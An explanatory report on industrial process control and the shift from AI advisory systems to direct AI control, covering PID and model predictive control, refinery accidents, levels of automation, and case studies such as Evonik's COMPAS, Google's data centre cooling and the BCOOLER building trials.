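# From AI Recommendations to Direct AI Control of Industrial Systems: Operator Trust and Oversight

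## How industrial processes are controlled and what operators do

Chemical plants, oil refineries and large cooling systems run day and night, and automatic controllers make most of the small corrections that keep them steady. An operator on shift runs the process from a control room and is responsible for its safety. Artificial intelligence (AI) can be added in two ways. In advisory mode, the AI system recommends an action, and the operator decides whether to carry it out. Under direct control, or closed-loop control, the AI system's actions take effect without a person entering them. Some operators follow the AI system's advice but refuse direct control, while others have asked for direct control.

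### A distillation column and its feedback loops

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Light components evaporate more readily and rise as vapour, while heavy ones run down as liquid. The two streams meet on a stack of trays, so the vapour grows richer in light components as it climbs. An unusually well-documented example is the raffinate splitter at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, which overflowed in 2005, leading to an explosion that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated, and its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes a tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall with 70 trays. Pumps sent a petroleum mixture in near the midpoint. A furnace heated liquid from the bottom of the tower and returned it below the lowest tray. Vapour left at the top and condensed, and a pump sent liquid, called "reflux",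 back to the top tray.

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their set points, which are target values for variables such as temperature or level. For a column, the disturbances include changes in the amount and composition of the feed.

The liquid level at the bottom of the splitter shows how a single loop works. A sensor measured the level, and a valve let heavy product out to storage. With the valve in "automatic", the control system moved it to keep the level constant. If the set point is 50 per cent and a surge of feed pushes the reading to 55, the controller subtracts the reading from the set point, gets an error of minus 5 and opens the valve further. More liquid leaves, the level falls, the error shrinks, and the controller measures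 again.

How far should the valve move? The standard answer is the PID controller, which adds up three terms:

m(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(t) dt + K_d de(t)/dt

Here m is the controller's output, e is the error, and an engineer tunes the three constants. The first term (proportional) responds to the present error, the second (integral) to the error that has built up over time, and the third (derivative) to how fast the error is changing. As Skogestad recounts, early plants needed one operator for each valve. The proportional controllers of the 1920s took over much of that work but tended to settle slightly off target, so someone had to correct them by hand until manufacturers added the integral term as an "automatic reset".

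Composition in a distillation column is hard to measure quickly. A gas chromatograph, the instrument that analyses it, may need more than 15 minutes for one sample, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*. Engineers therefore infer purity from temperatures inside the column. *Control and Estimation Co-Design via Envelope-Theorem Gradients* (2026) describes choosing the tray for the temperature sensor as one of the two classical layout decisions in distillation control.

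### Layers of control

A basic loop holds its set point whether or not that set point is sensible. Slower layers above the loop are responsible for choosing good set points. *MPC in Statoil*, a presentation by Strand, a control specialist at the Norwegian oil company, gives the usual time scales.

| Layer | Time scale | Work on a distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Seconds | Moves valves to hold levels, flows, pressures and temperatures at their set points |
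| Supervisory control | Minutes | Changes those set points to keep both products pure enough and the column within its limits |
| Economic optimisation | Hours | Picks the purities and throughput that earn the most |
| Planning and scheduling | Days to weeks | Decides which feeds to run and which products to make |

Each control layer acts more slowly than the one below so that the lower layer has time to respond. After a change of set point, a simple loop with time constant τ covers a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to the new value in time t, which is 63 per cent after one time constant and 98 per cent after four. If the layer above acts again much sooner, it is correcting a response that has not finished, and the two layers' corrections begin to interfere with each other. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be at least four times slower than the one below, and preferably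 ten.

People still do much of the work in the upper layers. Skogestad notes that decisions above basic control are often manual and that most industrial plants have no automatic optimisation layer. The slides *Supervisory control* list the operator and the software as alternatives at both the supervisory and optimisation levels. An AI system that supplies set points may therefore replace either another program or a person's judgement, depending on the plant.

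### Model predictive control

Adjustments to a column interact. More heat at the bottom drives light material out of the heavy product, but it also sends more heavy material up the column and raises the pressure. Separate control loops can end up reacting to one another's changes. Model predictive control (MPC), the main form of advanced process control (APC), coordinates the adjustments to account for these interactions.

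An MPC controller works with three groups of variables. It adjusts the manipulated variables to try to hold the controlled variables at a target or inside a range. Disturbance variables are influences that it can measure but cannot change. On a column like the splitter, the manipulated variables might be the set points for reflux flow and furnace heat, the controlled variables the two product purities and the pressure, and the disturbance the feed rate. The labels depend on the control layer. Reflux flow is the controlled variable of its own basic loop, while the MPC manipulates that loop's set point. As Strand explains, an MPC normally adjusts the set points of basic controllers, and those controllers move the valves.

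The controller then works through a cycle:

1. It predicts, from a model of the process, how the controlled variables will develop over the coming minutes or hours.
2. It searches for the series of moves that gives the best predicted result within the limits.
3. It sends only the first move of that series down to the basic controllers.
4. It takes new measurements and starts again, so that errors in the prediction do not pile up unnoticed.

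In a common definition of "best", which Skogestad gives for many variables at once, the controller minimises the sum over future time steps k of q(y_k − y_s,k)² + r(Δu_k)². The first term penalises the distance between the predicted value y and its set point y_s, and the second penalises the size of each move Δu. The larger r is relative to q, the smaller the controller's moves and the more slowly it corrects deviations from the set point.

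In Statoil's software, every manipulated variable has a high limit, a low limit and a maximum rate of change, and the controller meets these limits before any other goal. It then works through purities and other targets in order of priority, and drops the least important first when it cannot meet them all. The controller can move a variable only between its high and low limits, and operators sometimes narrow that range or switch the controller off.

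Engineers usually build the model by changing one variable at a time and recording how the plant responds. The model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. According to Oil & Gas Journal, even a fouled heat exchanger can spoil its predictions, and a sticky valve or a badly tuned lower-level control loop will undermine the whole controller. MPC increases profit by holding a plant at its most profitable limits, where a wrong prediction leaves the least margin. Companies have used MPC since the 1970s, and by the end of the 1980s it was common in refining and petrochemicals. Skogestad judges that other process industries have adopted it much more slowly than people expected.

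An economic optimiser, where one exists, sits above the MPC and minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products. Statoil built one at its Mongstad refinery for the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Strand reports that an earlier version, about 15 years old, never ran in closed loop, mainly because of how it priced the products and because its model did not match the plant. The new one gave advice from December 2011 until April 2012 and has since set targets directly, once a minute, through five MPC controllers.

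### The safety system

A separate safety system monitors a few critical measurements and shuts equipment down when one of them crosses a fixed threshold, whatever the controllers or the operator are doing. On the splitter, a trip cut the fuel to the furnace if liquid flow through the furnace tubes fell too low, because the tubes would otherwise overheat. The fuel valve would have closed even if an optimiser had signalled for more heat. Three relief valves, set to open at slightly different pressures just above 40 pounds per square inch, protected the tower. A high-level alarm switch was wired independently of the sensor that fed the control system.

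Such protection covers only the hazards it was designed for, and only while it works. The splitter had no automatic device to stop the feed when the level rose too high. On 23 March 2005 operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours while none flowed out. The level sensor, which could measure only near the bottom of the tower, was also faulty. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the display showed 7.9 feet and falling. The independent switch never sounded an alarm. The relief valves opened, but they discharged into an old drum with a stack open to the air, and the escaping vapour ignited.

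### Where newer AI fits

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) identifies two roles for AI in this hierarchy. A learned component can supply either set points in place of the optimiser or control moves in place of the MPC. In the first case, a model trained on the plant's records might predict steam use from the set points and the feed. A search program then tries many combinations of set points on the model and keeps the one with the lowest predicted steam use within the limits. The result is a short list of set points, which an operator can type in or a data link can send.

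Reinforcement learning suits the second opening. The program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns which actions lead to higher reward over time. Many early actions are bad, so engineers usually train the program on a simulation of the column. The result is a policy, a rule that turns current readings directly into moves without planning afresh at every step. *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, recounts that in 2022 a controller of this kind ran a butadiene distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan for 35 days. Operators there had previously controlled two critical valves by hand.

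AI agents are the latest technology proposed for the supervisory layer. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) uses them in that layer, behind a safety gate that people can audit.

Whether advisory mode is practical depends largely on the control layer. An operator can enter a new set point once an hour, but not every few seconds for a whole shift.

### The operator's shift

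When the Texas City unit was running normally, one board operator looked after it and two other units from the control screens. Three outside operators worked on the equipment, and four crews rotated through 12-hour shifts. Much of a shift is routine work, such as adjusting a set point when the feed changes, checking whether readings agree, or sending somebody out to look at a valve. Axel Lorenz of Siemens, which sells automation, told Chemical Processing that operators still spend significant time watching screens, acknowledging alarms, tracing causes and finding the right procedure.

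The pace of work rises sharply during an upset, a disturbance that the controllers cannot absorb. Before a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, more than 3,700 alarms went off in 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. The investigators found that the alarms overwhelmed the board operators and delayed their response to the important ones. The CSB later recorded that the refinery's new owner now tracks every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

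Start-ups are dangerous too. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before BP, found in 15 years of its own data that incidents were ten times more likely during start-up than in normal running. On the morning of the explosion, the written procedure told the operator to put the splitter's level valve in automatic at 50 per cent. The day board operator kept it closed, believing that the instructions were to send no heavy product to storage. Experience was another reason to keep it closed, because the level usually dropped once liquid began to circulate, and too low a level could trip the furnace and end the start-up. The displayed level stayed far above 50 per cent all morning, so a controller in automatic would have opened the valve.

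That operator also started the day with little information. At handover, the outgoing operator tells the incoming one what state the unit is in and what has gone wrong. The person who had filled the tower overnight left about an hour early, and the control room logbook held a single line: "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." The day board operator took it to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full as well. BP had no rule about what a handover must contain.

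### Advice and direct control since the 1950s

Computers were both advising operators and controlling processes by about 1960. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959) described computers that calculated yields and balances as "operating guides", which the operator used to reset the controllers. It contrasted them with a computer that moved the set points itself. In March 1959 a computer with 14 control outputs went on line at Texaco's Port Arthur refinery. Five outputs acted directly on reactor feed valves and the other nine adjusted set points (Bennett, 2002, *Control and the Digital Computer*). Three years later Monsanto let a computer run all ten loops of a distillation column in Texas City in a three-month trial. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) reported that every loop responded at least as well as under conventional controllers. In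 the paper's design for such systems, the operator could override the computer, but if the computer failed, the whole process could stop, whereas a broken conventional controller would take out one loop. Freilich had already noted an advantage of advisory computers, which was that if one failed, the plant would be no worse off than before, because the operator was still running it.

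## The steps between giving advice and taking control

Between a computer that only advises and one that sets a column's temperature by itself, there are several intermediate arrangements. The usual way to describe them comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Most later writers use a condensed version:

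1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
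9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are advisory. At level 5, which engineers call consent, the computer enters the new value only after a person approves it. Level 6 (veto) and above are direct control, because the computer can act without any response from a person.

The original 1978 table ran to three pages, and condensing it removed details that matter in a control room. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) returned to the original in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. At level 6, the original has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list mentions only a restricted time. An eight-step version for petroleum engineers, in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, has the computer act "unless human disapproves" and does not mention time. Johnson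 and colleagues also noticed that the original assumes a person can stop the machine but includes no stop function. The original's title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole systems.

### Four stages and one ranking

The ten levels mostly describe who chooses an action and who carries it out. A plant also needs someone or something to take measurements and work out what they mean. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed four stages, each with its own level of automation. On a distillation column, they are:

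- **Acquiring information:** reading temperatures, flows and pressures, and selecting which ones to show the operator.
- **Analysing information:** estimating product purity from those readings and predicting how it will change.
- **Selecting an action:** settling on a temperature rise of 2 °C, say, over a smaller rise or more reflux.
- **Implementing the action:** entering the new set point in the basic controller.

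Other fields use much the same division. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, lists four steps for nuclear plants: monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. National Highways' *Autonomy Capability Levels*, a British scale for autonomous machines, scores observing, understanding, deciding and acting separately, and has a fifth score for responsibility.

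Degree of automation combines levels and stages into one ranking. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it does more of the work within a stage or automates a later stage. An AI system that chooses and enters a column temperature therefore ranks above one that only chooses it. Researchers use the ranking to pool experiments on how people cope when automation fails.

Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Suppose system A estimates purity by itself but proposes nothing, while system B leaves most of the analysis to the operator and lists a few possible set points. A does more at an early stage, and B does a little at a later one. Ranking them would require deciding how much analysis is worth one step of selection, but the levels give only an order and don't measure the size of each step.

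Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an order. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they are, the filter may determine the outcome, even though finding options seems like a smaller task than choosing one. A false measurement can have a similar effect. At Texas City, the operators controlled the feed and the valves but relied on a false reading of the liquid level.

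Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in process-control simulators, agree with another researcher's criticism that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems. Levels and stages are useful for describing a design precisely, but less useful for predicting how well it will work.

### One recommendation in six arrangements

Suppose a column's temperature set point is 92 °C, and an AI system recommends raising it by 2 °C because it calculates that 94 °C would keep more light material out of the heavy product. Each arrangement below uses the same calculation and the same basic loop to adjust the heat.

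| Arrangement | Who starts the change | Time to stop it | If nobody responds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed: the screen shows predicted results for several temperatures | The operator, who picks 94 °C and types it in | No deadline | Stays at 92 °C | 2–3 |
| Recommended: the screen singles out 94 °C | The operator, who types it in | No deadline | Stays at 92 °C | 4 |
| Executed on consent | The AI system, after the operator clicks "approve" | No deadline before the click | Stays at 92 °C | 5 |
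| Executed unless vetoed | The AI system, when a countdown ends | The countdown, say 10 minutes | Goes to 94 °C | 6 |
| Executed and reported | The AI system, at once | None beforehand; the operator can only reverse it | Goes to 94 °C | 7 |
| Executed silently | The AI system, at once | None beforehand; reversal waits until somebody notices | Goes to 94 °C | 8–10 |

In the first three arrangements, the operator can wait before responding to a recommendation, but if the feed changes in the meantime, 94 °C may no longer be right. A system that works by consent should therefore recalculate or withdraw a recommendation that nobody has answered.

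A ten-minute countdown may be too short if operators have other things to deal with. At the alarm rate that preceded the Toledo refinery fire, about 50 alarms would arrive in that time.

When the AI system acts first and reports afterwards, the column begins to warm before anyone has read the message. If the temperature follows a simple response with a time constant of 10 minutes, it will have risen by 2(1 − e^(−0.5)), or about 0.8 °C, after 5 minutes. If an operator restores the old set point then, the column will still be about 0.3 °C too warm 10 minutes later.

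Consent and veto can look almost identical on a screen, with the same message and the same buttons. The difference is in what happens when nobody answers. Suppose that operators leave a fraction s of recommendations unanswered, and that a fraction p of those are wrong. Carrying out a right one gains b, and carrying out a wrong one costs h. If operators always judge correctly when they do respond (a generous assumption), the average advantage of veto over consent is:

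s[(1 − p)b − ph]

The share of recommendations that operators leave unanswered, s, affects how much better or worse veto is, but not whether it is better. If one unanswered recommendation in 50 is wrong, veto is better as long as a bad change loses less than 49 times what a good one gains. That may well be true of a 2 °C change in a steady column, but probably not of a move that could trip the furnace. The error rate among unanswered recommendations could also be higher than the system's average, because operators are most likely to leave messages unanswered during an upset, when the model may be least accurate.

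Silent execution conflicts with the principle that automation should never act or fail silently, which PetroWiki takes from Billings's writing on aviation automation. Taken literally, the principle would rule out an ordinary PID loop, which moves its valve all day without notifying anyone. Operators can accept this because they can see the loop's set point and often chose it themselves. If an AI system silently changes the set point, they lose that reference, and the next shift may find the column at 94 °C with no record of why.

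In most plants, the safety system comes closest to level 10, although a trip normally sets off an alarm. It needs no AI, so a high level of automation does not imply a sophisticated machine.

Real designs skip some of these arrangements and add others. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant planned for a German plant where REHAU makes plastic edge bands. Eight settings regulate the pressure at which the machines force out molten plastic. At the lowest level of the plan, the operator chooses the settings and the assistant predicts the product's quality. The ten-level scale has no such level, because its computer makes proposals but never checks a person's. At successively higher levels, the assistant suggests settings, sets one combination and asks the operator to confirm it, and regulates the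 process under supervision. The plan has no veto step between confirmation and automatic regulation.

### COMPAS, a current advisory system

COMPAS, an AI system at Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemicals company Evonik, uses the "recommended" arrangement. It runs at sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One of its tasks is to help separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar molecules. Because the molecules are similar, separating them takes a lot of energy, and plants often use even more to keep a safety margin on purity.

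Evonik explained in November 2026 how COMPAS works. Engineers built a conventional simulation from physical models and checked it against operating data. They simulated more than a million operating scenarios with it, then trained AI models to reproduce the results. The original calculations could take hours. COMPAS puts a recommendation on the operators' dashboard within seconds, and the operator makes the final decision.

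Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. The project team sees potential for long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent.

COMPAS does most of the analysis and proposes the action, but a person has to implement it. The 6 per cent steam saving therefore reflects both the quality of the advice and the operators' use of it. Direct control might save more if operators are slow to act on good recommendations, or less if they are rejecting bad ones.

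### The industry's own scales

Process companies have borrowed many of their autonomy levels from self-driving cars. Wiese applied the car industry's levels to industrial automation for the equipment maker ABB in *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, and *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (2019) proposed levels for the process industry. ARC Advisory Group published another scale in 2020, which runs from 0 to 5. The table follows the summary in Chemical Processing and adds examples for levels 0 to 3.

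| ARC level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People make all decisions and do all the work | An operator adjusting a valve by hand |
| 1 | Basic technology supports people's decisions | A dashboard of recommendations |
| 2 | Control loops hold process variables automatically | A PID loop |
| 3 | Automation recognises defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits | A program that cuts the feed when a level is too high |
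| 4 | The system makes certain decisions itself and notifies operators | Switching to a standby pump after a failure |
| 5 | The facility largely directs itself | A plant that needs minimal human intervention |

The scale does not fit AI advice well. By its wording, an AI adviser that only supports decisions belongs at level 1, below the PID loop that carries out its recommendations. The levels also don't distinguish systems that need an operator's approval to act from those that act unless the operator objects. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* draws a clearer line on a similar scale, with operators leading up to level 2 and the autonomous system leading at levels 3 and 4. But a system that proposes every change and waits for approval could arguably fall on either side.

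One plant can also be at several levels. Wiese gives start-up as an example of level 0, because operators run the plant themselves during that phase, even if automatic controllers take over later. At the level just below the top in Yokogawa's *symbiotic autonomy in the process industry*, operators must still take control if specific conditions are not met. Yokogawa, which sells control systems, calls the top level "highly idealised".

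Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, in *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, object that ARC's descriptions are too general to guide implementation, and present an alternative from WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use automation in their plants.

This vagueness matters when companies turn the levels into statistics. Schneider Electric, which sells automation, surveyed 400 executives in 12 countries and reported that energy and chemical companies average 3.52 on ARC's scale. They aim for 4.02 by 2030, which the survey equates with "80% autonomy". These figures treat the levels as evenly spaced, but nothing in the definitions supports that. The average also doesn't show how often a person must approve an action.

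Johnson and colleagues explain that "autonomy" can mean either working without help or being free from outside control. Evonik and Siemens, which are developing autonomous plant technology together, define it as a plant's ability to run, optimise and adapt safely with minimal human intervention. Their definition covers how much help the plant needs, but not whether an operator may overrule it.

### Hard cases

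An operator who accepts every recommendation is still working in advisory mode. If that operator leaves the room, no recommendation takes effect and the column stays at 92 °C. The record of acceptances does not show whether the operator checked the recommendations, because a careful operator with an excellent adviser would produce the same record. Knowing the adviser's error rate allows a stronger inference. If each recommendation independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 500 are all right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so an operator who accepted all 500 has almost certainly approved at least one mistake.

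Now suppose that the AI system has direct control and needs no approval, but may move the set point only between 91.9 and 92.1 °C. It cannot raise the temperature by 2 °C. Johnson and colleagues argue that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A description of "direct control" therefore means little unless it includes the operating limits. Those limits must cover the total movement as well as each step. A system that may add 0.1 °C every minute, without an overall limit, could reach 94 °C in 20 minutes.

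An "accept all" button is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the recommendations already exist when the operator clicks. If one click approves twelve recommendations on the screen, the operator has consented to them, though perhaps without reading all twelve. Approving them separately could be worse, because an optimiser may have calculated the changes as a package, and more heat without the matching change in reflux could push the column off target. If the click also approves whatever the system recommends during the rest of the shift, the system has direct control, even if it is labelled approval on the screen, because later actions will take effect before anyone has seen them.

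### Authority, influence and reversal

These cases are confusing unless we separate three aspects of "control". Formal authority is about whose approval a change needs. Real influence is how much the person or the machine affects the outcome. Reversibility is about whether anyone can undo the change, how quickly and at what cost.

When an operator accepts every recommendation, the AI system has most of the influence even though the operator has all the authority. An AI system limited to a range of 91.9 to 92.1 °C has authority over its own moves but very little influence on the column. Changing the approval button might not change either situation much. To give the operator more influence, a designer might show the alternatives that the AI system rejected, or let the operator propose a setting first, as in the REHAU plan.

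An operator with formal authority to refuse has the final say on any single recommendation they examine. That authority is less clearly the most important factor when the operator sees only what the system has selected, or has dozens of other messages to answer. It still matters in those cases because it determines what happens when nobody responds and may affect who is accountable for the result.

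How easily a mistake can be reversed depends heavily on the process. If an AI system silently raises a column's temperature by 2 °C and somebody notices within minutes, restoring the set point will bring the column back. After several hours, off-specification product may have mixed with good product in a storage tank, and restoring the set point will not separate them. An operator's approval does not make such a mistake easier to undo. A plant can therefore hand over small, visible and quickly reversible moves to the AI at fairly low risk. Before an irreversible move, the approval step may be the last chance to prevent a mistake, so the operator needs enough time and information to refuse.

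## Direct AI control in data centres, buildings and a chemical plant

In 2016 operators at Google's data centres carried out an AI system's cooling recommendations by hand, but two years later the system was changing the settings itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later tested a similar controller in two commercial facilities, and the Japanese company Yokogawa used an AI controller to operate two valves at a chemical plant. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that built the systems, and they measured energy use much more carefully than they recorded operators' opinions.

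### Google's data centres

Nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat. A data centre removes this heat with pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines that cool water) and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. These machines affect one another, and the best combination of settings changes with the weather and the load.

Google's use of machine learning to improve data centre efficiency began as a side project. Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, credited it to Jim Gao, a data centre engineer who used the time Google sets aside for work outside an employee's main job. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a later version that DeepMind helped improve. Its neural networks learned from past temperatures, pump speeds, set points and other records to predict power usage effectiveness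 (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to catch recommendations that would take the plant outside its limits.

Engineers tested the system at one live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. With them on, cooling used 40 per cent less energy, and the overhead part of PUE fell by 15 per cent. Both figures describe the same saving, because cooling is only part of the overhead. For example, a building with a PUE of 1.12 uses 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 that its computers use. A 15 per cent cut saves 1.8 units. If that is 40 per cent of the cooling energy, cooling was using 4.5 units, and electrical losses and other inefficiencies accounted for the other 7.5.

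The operators still had to check and implement each recommendation. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators told the developers they had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment rather than less. But they also said that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether Google could achieve similar savings without manual implementation.

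MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, a copy of a ZDNet report, attributed the AI's larger role to a request from the operators. Gamble and Gao say only that the operators asked about manual work, and it is unclear whether any of them proposed direct control. The operators' complaint was about the work of following the AI's advice, and they seem to have thought the advice itself was good.

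Google's direct control system makes a decision every five minutes, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each one, the work would take almost five hours. Google's accounts don't include the frequency of the earlier recommendations, so the real burden may have been lighter. A system that doesn't have to wait for people can also act more often, so some of the benefit of direct control may come from faster adjustment rather than better decisions.

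Every five minutes, cloud software collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It selects the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfy its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checks these actions against its own limits before carrying them out. This double check is one of eight safeguards. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to conventional rules.

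The improvement over past performance was 12 per cent when autonomous control began and about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that had needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton would need 0.42 after a 30 per cent improvement.

Gamble and Gao attributed the rise to more data. The number of training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018, the period in their graph. The weather could also have contributed, since the nine months included a winter and Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, praised the way the system used winter conditions to produce colder water. The graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been in control for less than a year. Gamble and Gao did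 not explain how they filled the rest of that window, or whether they adjusted for weather. The system may well have improved with experience, but the graph doesn't show how much of the rise came from learning and how much from seasonal changes.

Google also deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, accepting smaller energy savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

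### Why 40 per cent and 30 per cent are not comparable

The measurements behind the two headline figures differ in almost every respect, so the gap of ten percentage points between them is not good evidence that Google did worse after moving from advice to direct control.

| | 2016 recommendations | 2018 direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per ton of cooling |
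| Compared with | The same site with recommendations switched off | Historical performance before AI control |
| Where | One data centre | Several data centres, on average |
| Period | On-off tests, with one typical day published | Nine months |
| Operating range | Not stated | Deliberately narrow |

The baseline matters most, because "before AI control" could mean before Google used any AI for cooling, or it could include the period when operators followed the AI's recommendations. Suppose cooling used 100 units of energy under conventional rules and 60 under the recommendations. If the published 30 per cent saving is relative to the conventional rules, cooling used 70 units under direct control, which is worse than under the recommendations. If it is relative to the period of recommendations, cooling used 42 units, which is much better.

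Neither total is likely to be exactly right, because the 40 per cent figure comes from tests at one site. Evans and Gao described it both as a consistent reduction and as a reduction of "up to 40 percent".

### What Google's accounts leave out

During a tornado watch, the AI system at a data centre in the American Midwest changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), which relayed a Data Center Knowledge article. On closer inspection, the settings saved energy under those conditions. The short account does not cover whether any operators wanted to override the settings, or how long they took to work out that the changes were sensible. An operator facing a possible tornado might also care more about spare cooling capacity than about saving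 energy.

Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, said that engineers already trusted the system and that there were few issues (ZME Science, 2018). Fuenffinger, the only operator whom Gamble and Gao quoted, was enthusiastic. But a vice president can't speak for every control room, and a company is unlikely to quote a sceptic in its own announcement.

Google's accounts do not give the share of recommendations that operators rejected between 2016 and 2018, how often operators later left AI control and why, or how many had complained about manual implementation. These records would be more informative than either statement. The request is good evidence that some experienced operators wanted less manual work, but others may have preferred to keep the final decision.

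### The trials in commercial buildings

Cooling needs are fairly steady in a Google data centre but change in a commercial building as people come and go. A large commercial building may also have several chillers to coordinate. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested direct control at two such sites in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, working with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

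Both plants already ran automatically on conventional rules, called a sequence of operations, that determined when equipment turned on and which set points it received. The new controller, BCOOLER, could replace those rules. Every five minutes, it used 50 measurements to choose 12 values, including chiller temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. Luo and colleagues called its outputs recommendations, but BCOOLER controlled the plants directly, because the building system accepted them automatically once an operator had enabled AI control.

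At each step, BCOOLER generated as many as 100,000 combinations of settings that met the fixed limits on its actions. Ten neural networks then predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. If a sensor reading had to stay below a limit u, a combination a passed only if:

μ_c(a) + σ_c(a) ≤ u

Here μ_c is the average of the networks' predictions and σ_c their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.5 °F. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees, but fails if it is 0.7. Among the combinations that passed, BCOOLER usually chose the one with the lowest value of:

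μ_E(a) + σ_E(a)

where E is energy use. This favoured settings that the networks agreed would save energy. About 5 per cent of the time, BCOOLER instead tried a promising combination on which they disagreed, in order to collect useful data. Somebody watching the plant could therefore see a setting that was an experiment rather than the controller's best estimate.

### How much energy the buildings saved

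Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing rules for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted each comparison by how often those conditions occurred. For example, if a controller saved 15 per cent in conditions that made up 60 per cent of the time and 5 per cent in the rest, its overall saving would be 11 per cent.

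BCOOLER saved about 9 per cent at the university and 13 per cent at the commercial complex. It kept temperatures and other readings within their limits about as reliably as the rule-based controller did. These savings are smaller than those Google reported for its data centres, but the experiment is much stronger evidence because the two controllers ran under similar conditions on neighbouring days.

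The savings could be higher or lower elsewhere. Trane tuned the existing rules while preparing the sites, so BCOOLER was compared with better rules than an average building would have. But the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load high. Equipment running near full capacity leaves a controller fewer choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

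The survey is also cautious about calling Google's data centre system reinforcement learning without a public primary source to confirm it. However, Luo and colleagues described BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres, which is some evidence that the label fits.

### Constraints that nobody had written down

The hardest part of the building trials was specifying what the software must not do. Facility managers could easily recognise a problem when they saw one, but listing every possible problem in advance, in mathematical form, was much harder, and they had never needed to do it before. The final list had 59 constraints on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards.

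Some of these constraints conflicted, so at times no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and the conventional controller took over again. The developers also compared the two controllers' choices and found that the conventional controller sometimes took actions that BCOOLER would have chosen too if its constraints had allowed them. Trane and the developers relaxed the constraints in both situations. A few limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers violated them.

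Such problems probably arose because people had been handling exceptions without writing them down. They do not show that the AI failed or that the managers were too cautious. Moving to direct control forced the staff to turn that unwritten knowledge into explicit limits, and they could find some of the mistakes only by running the system.

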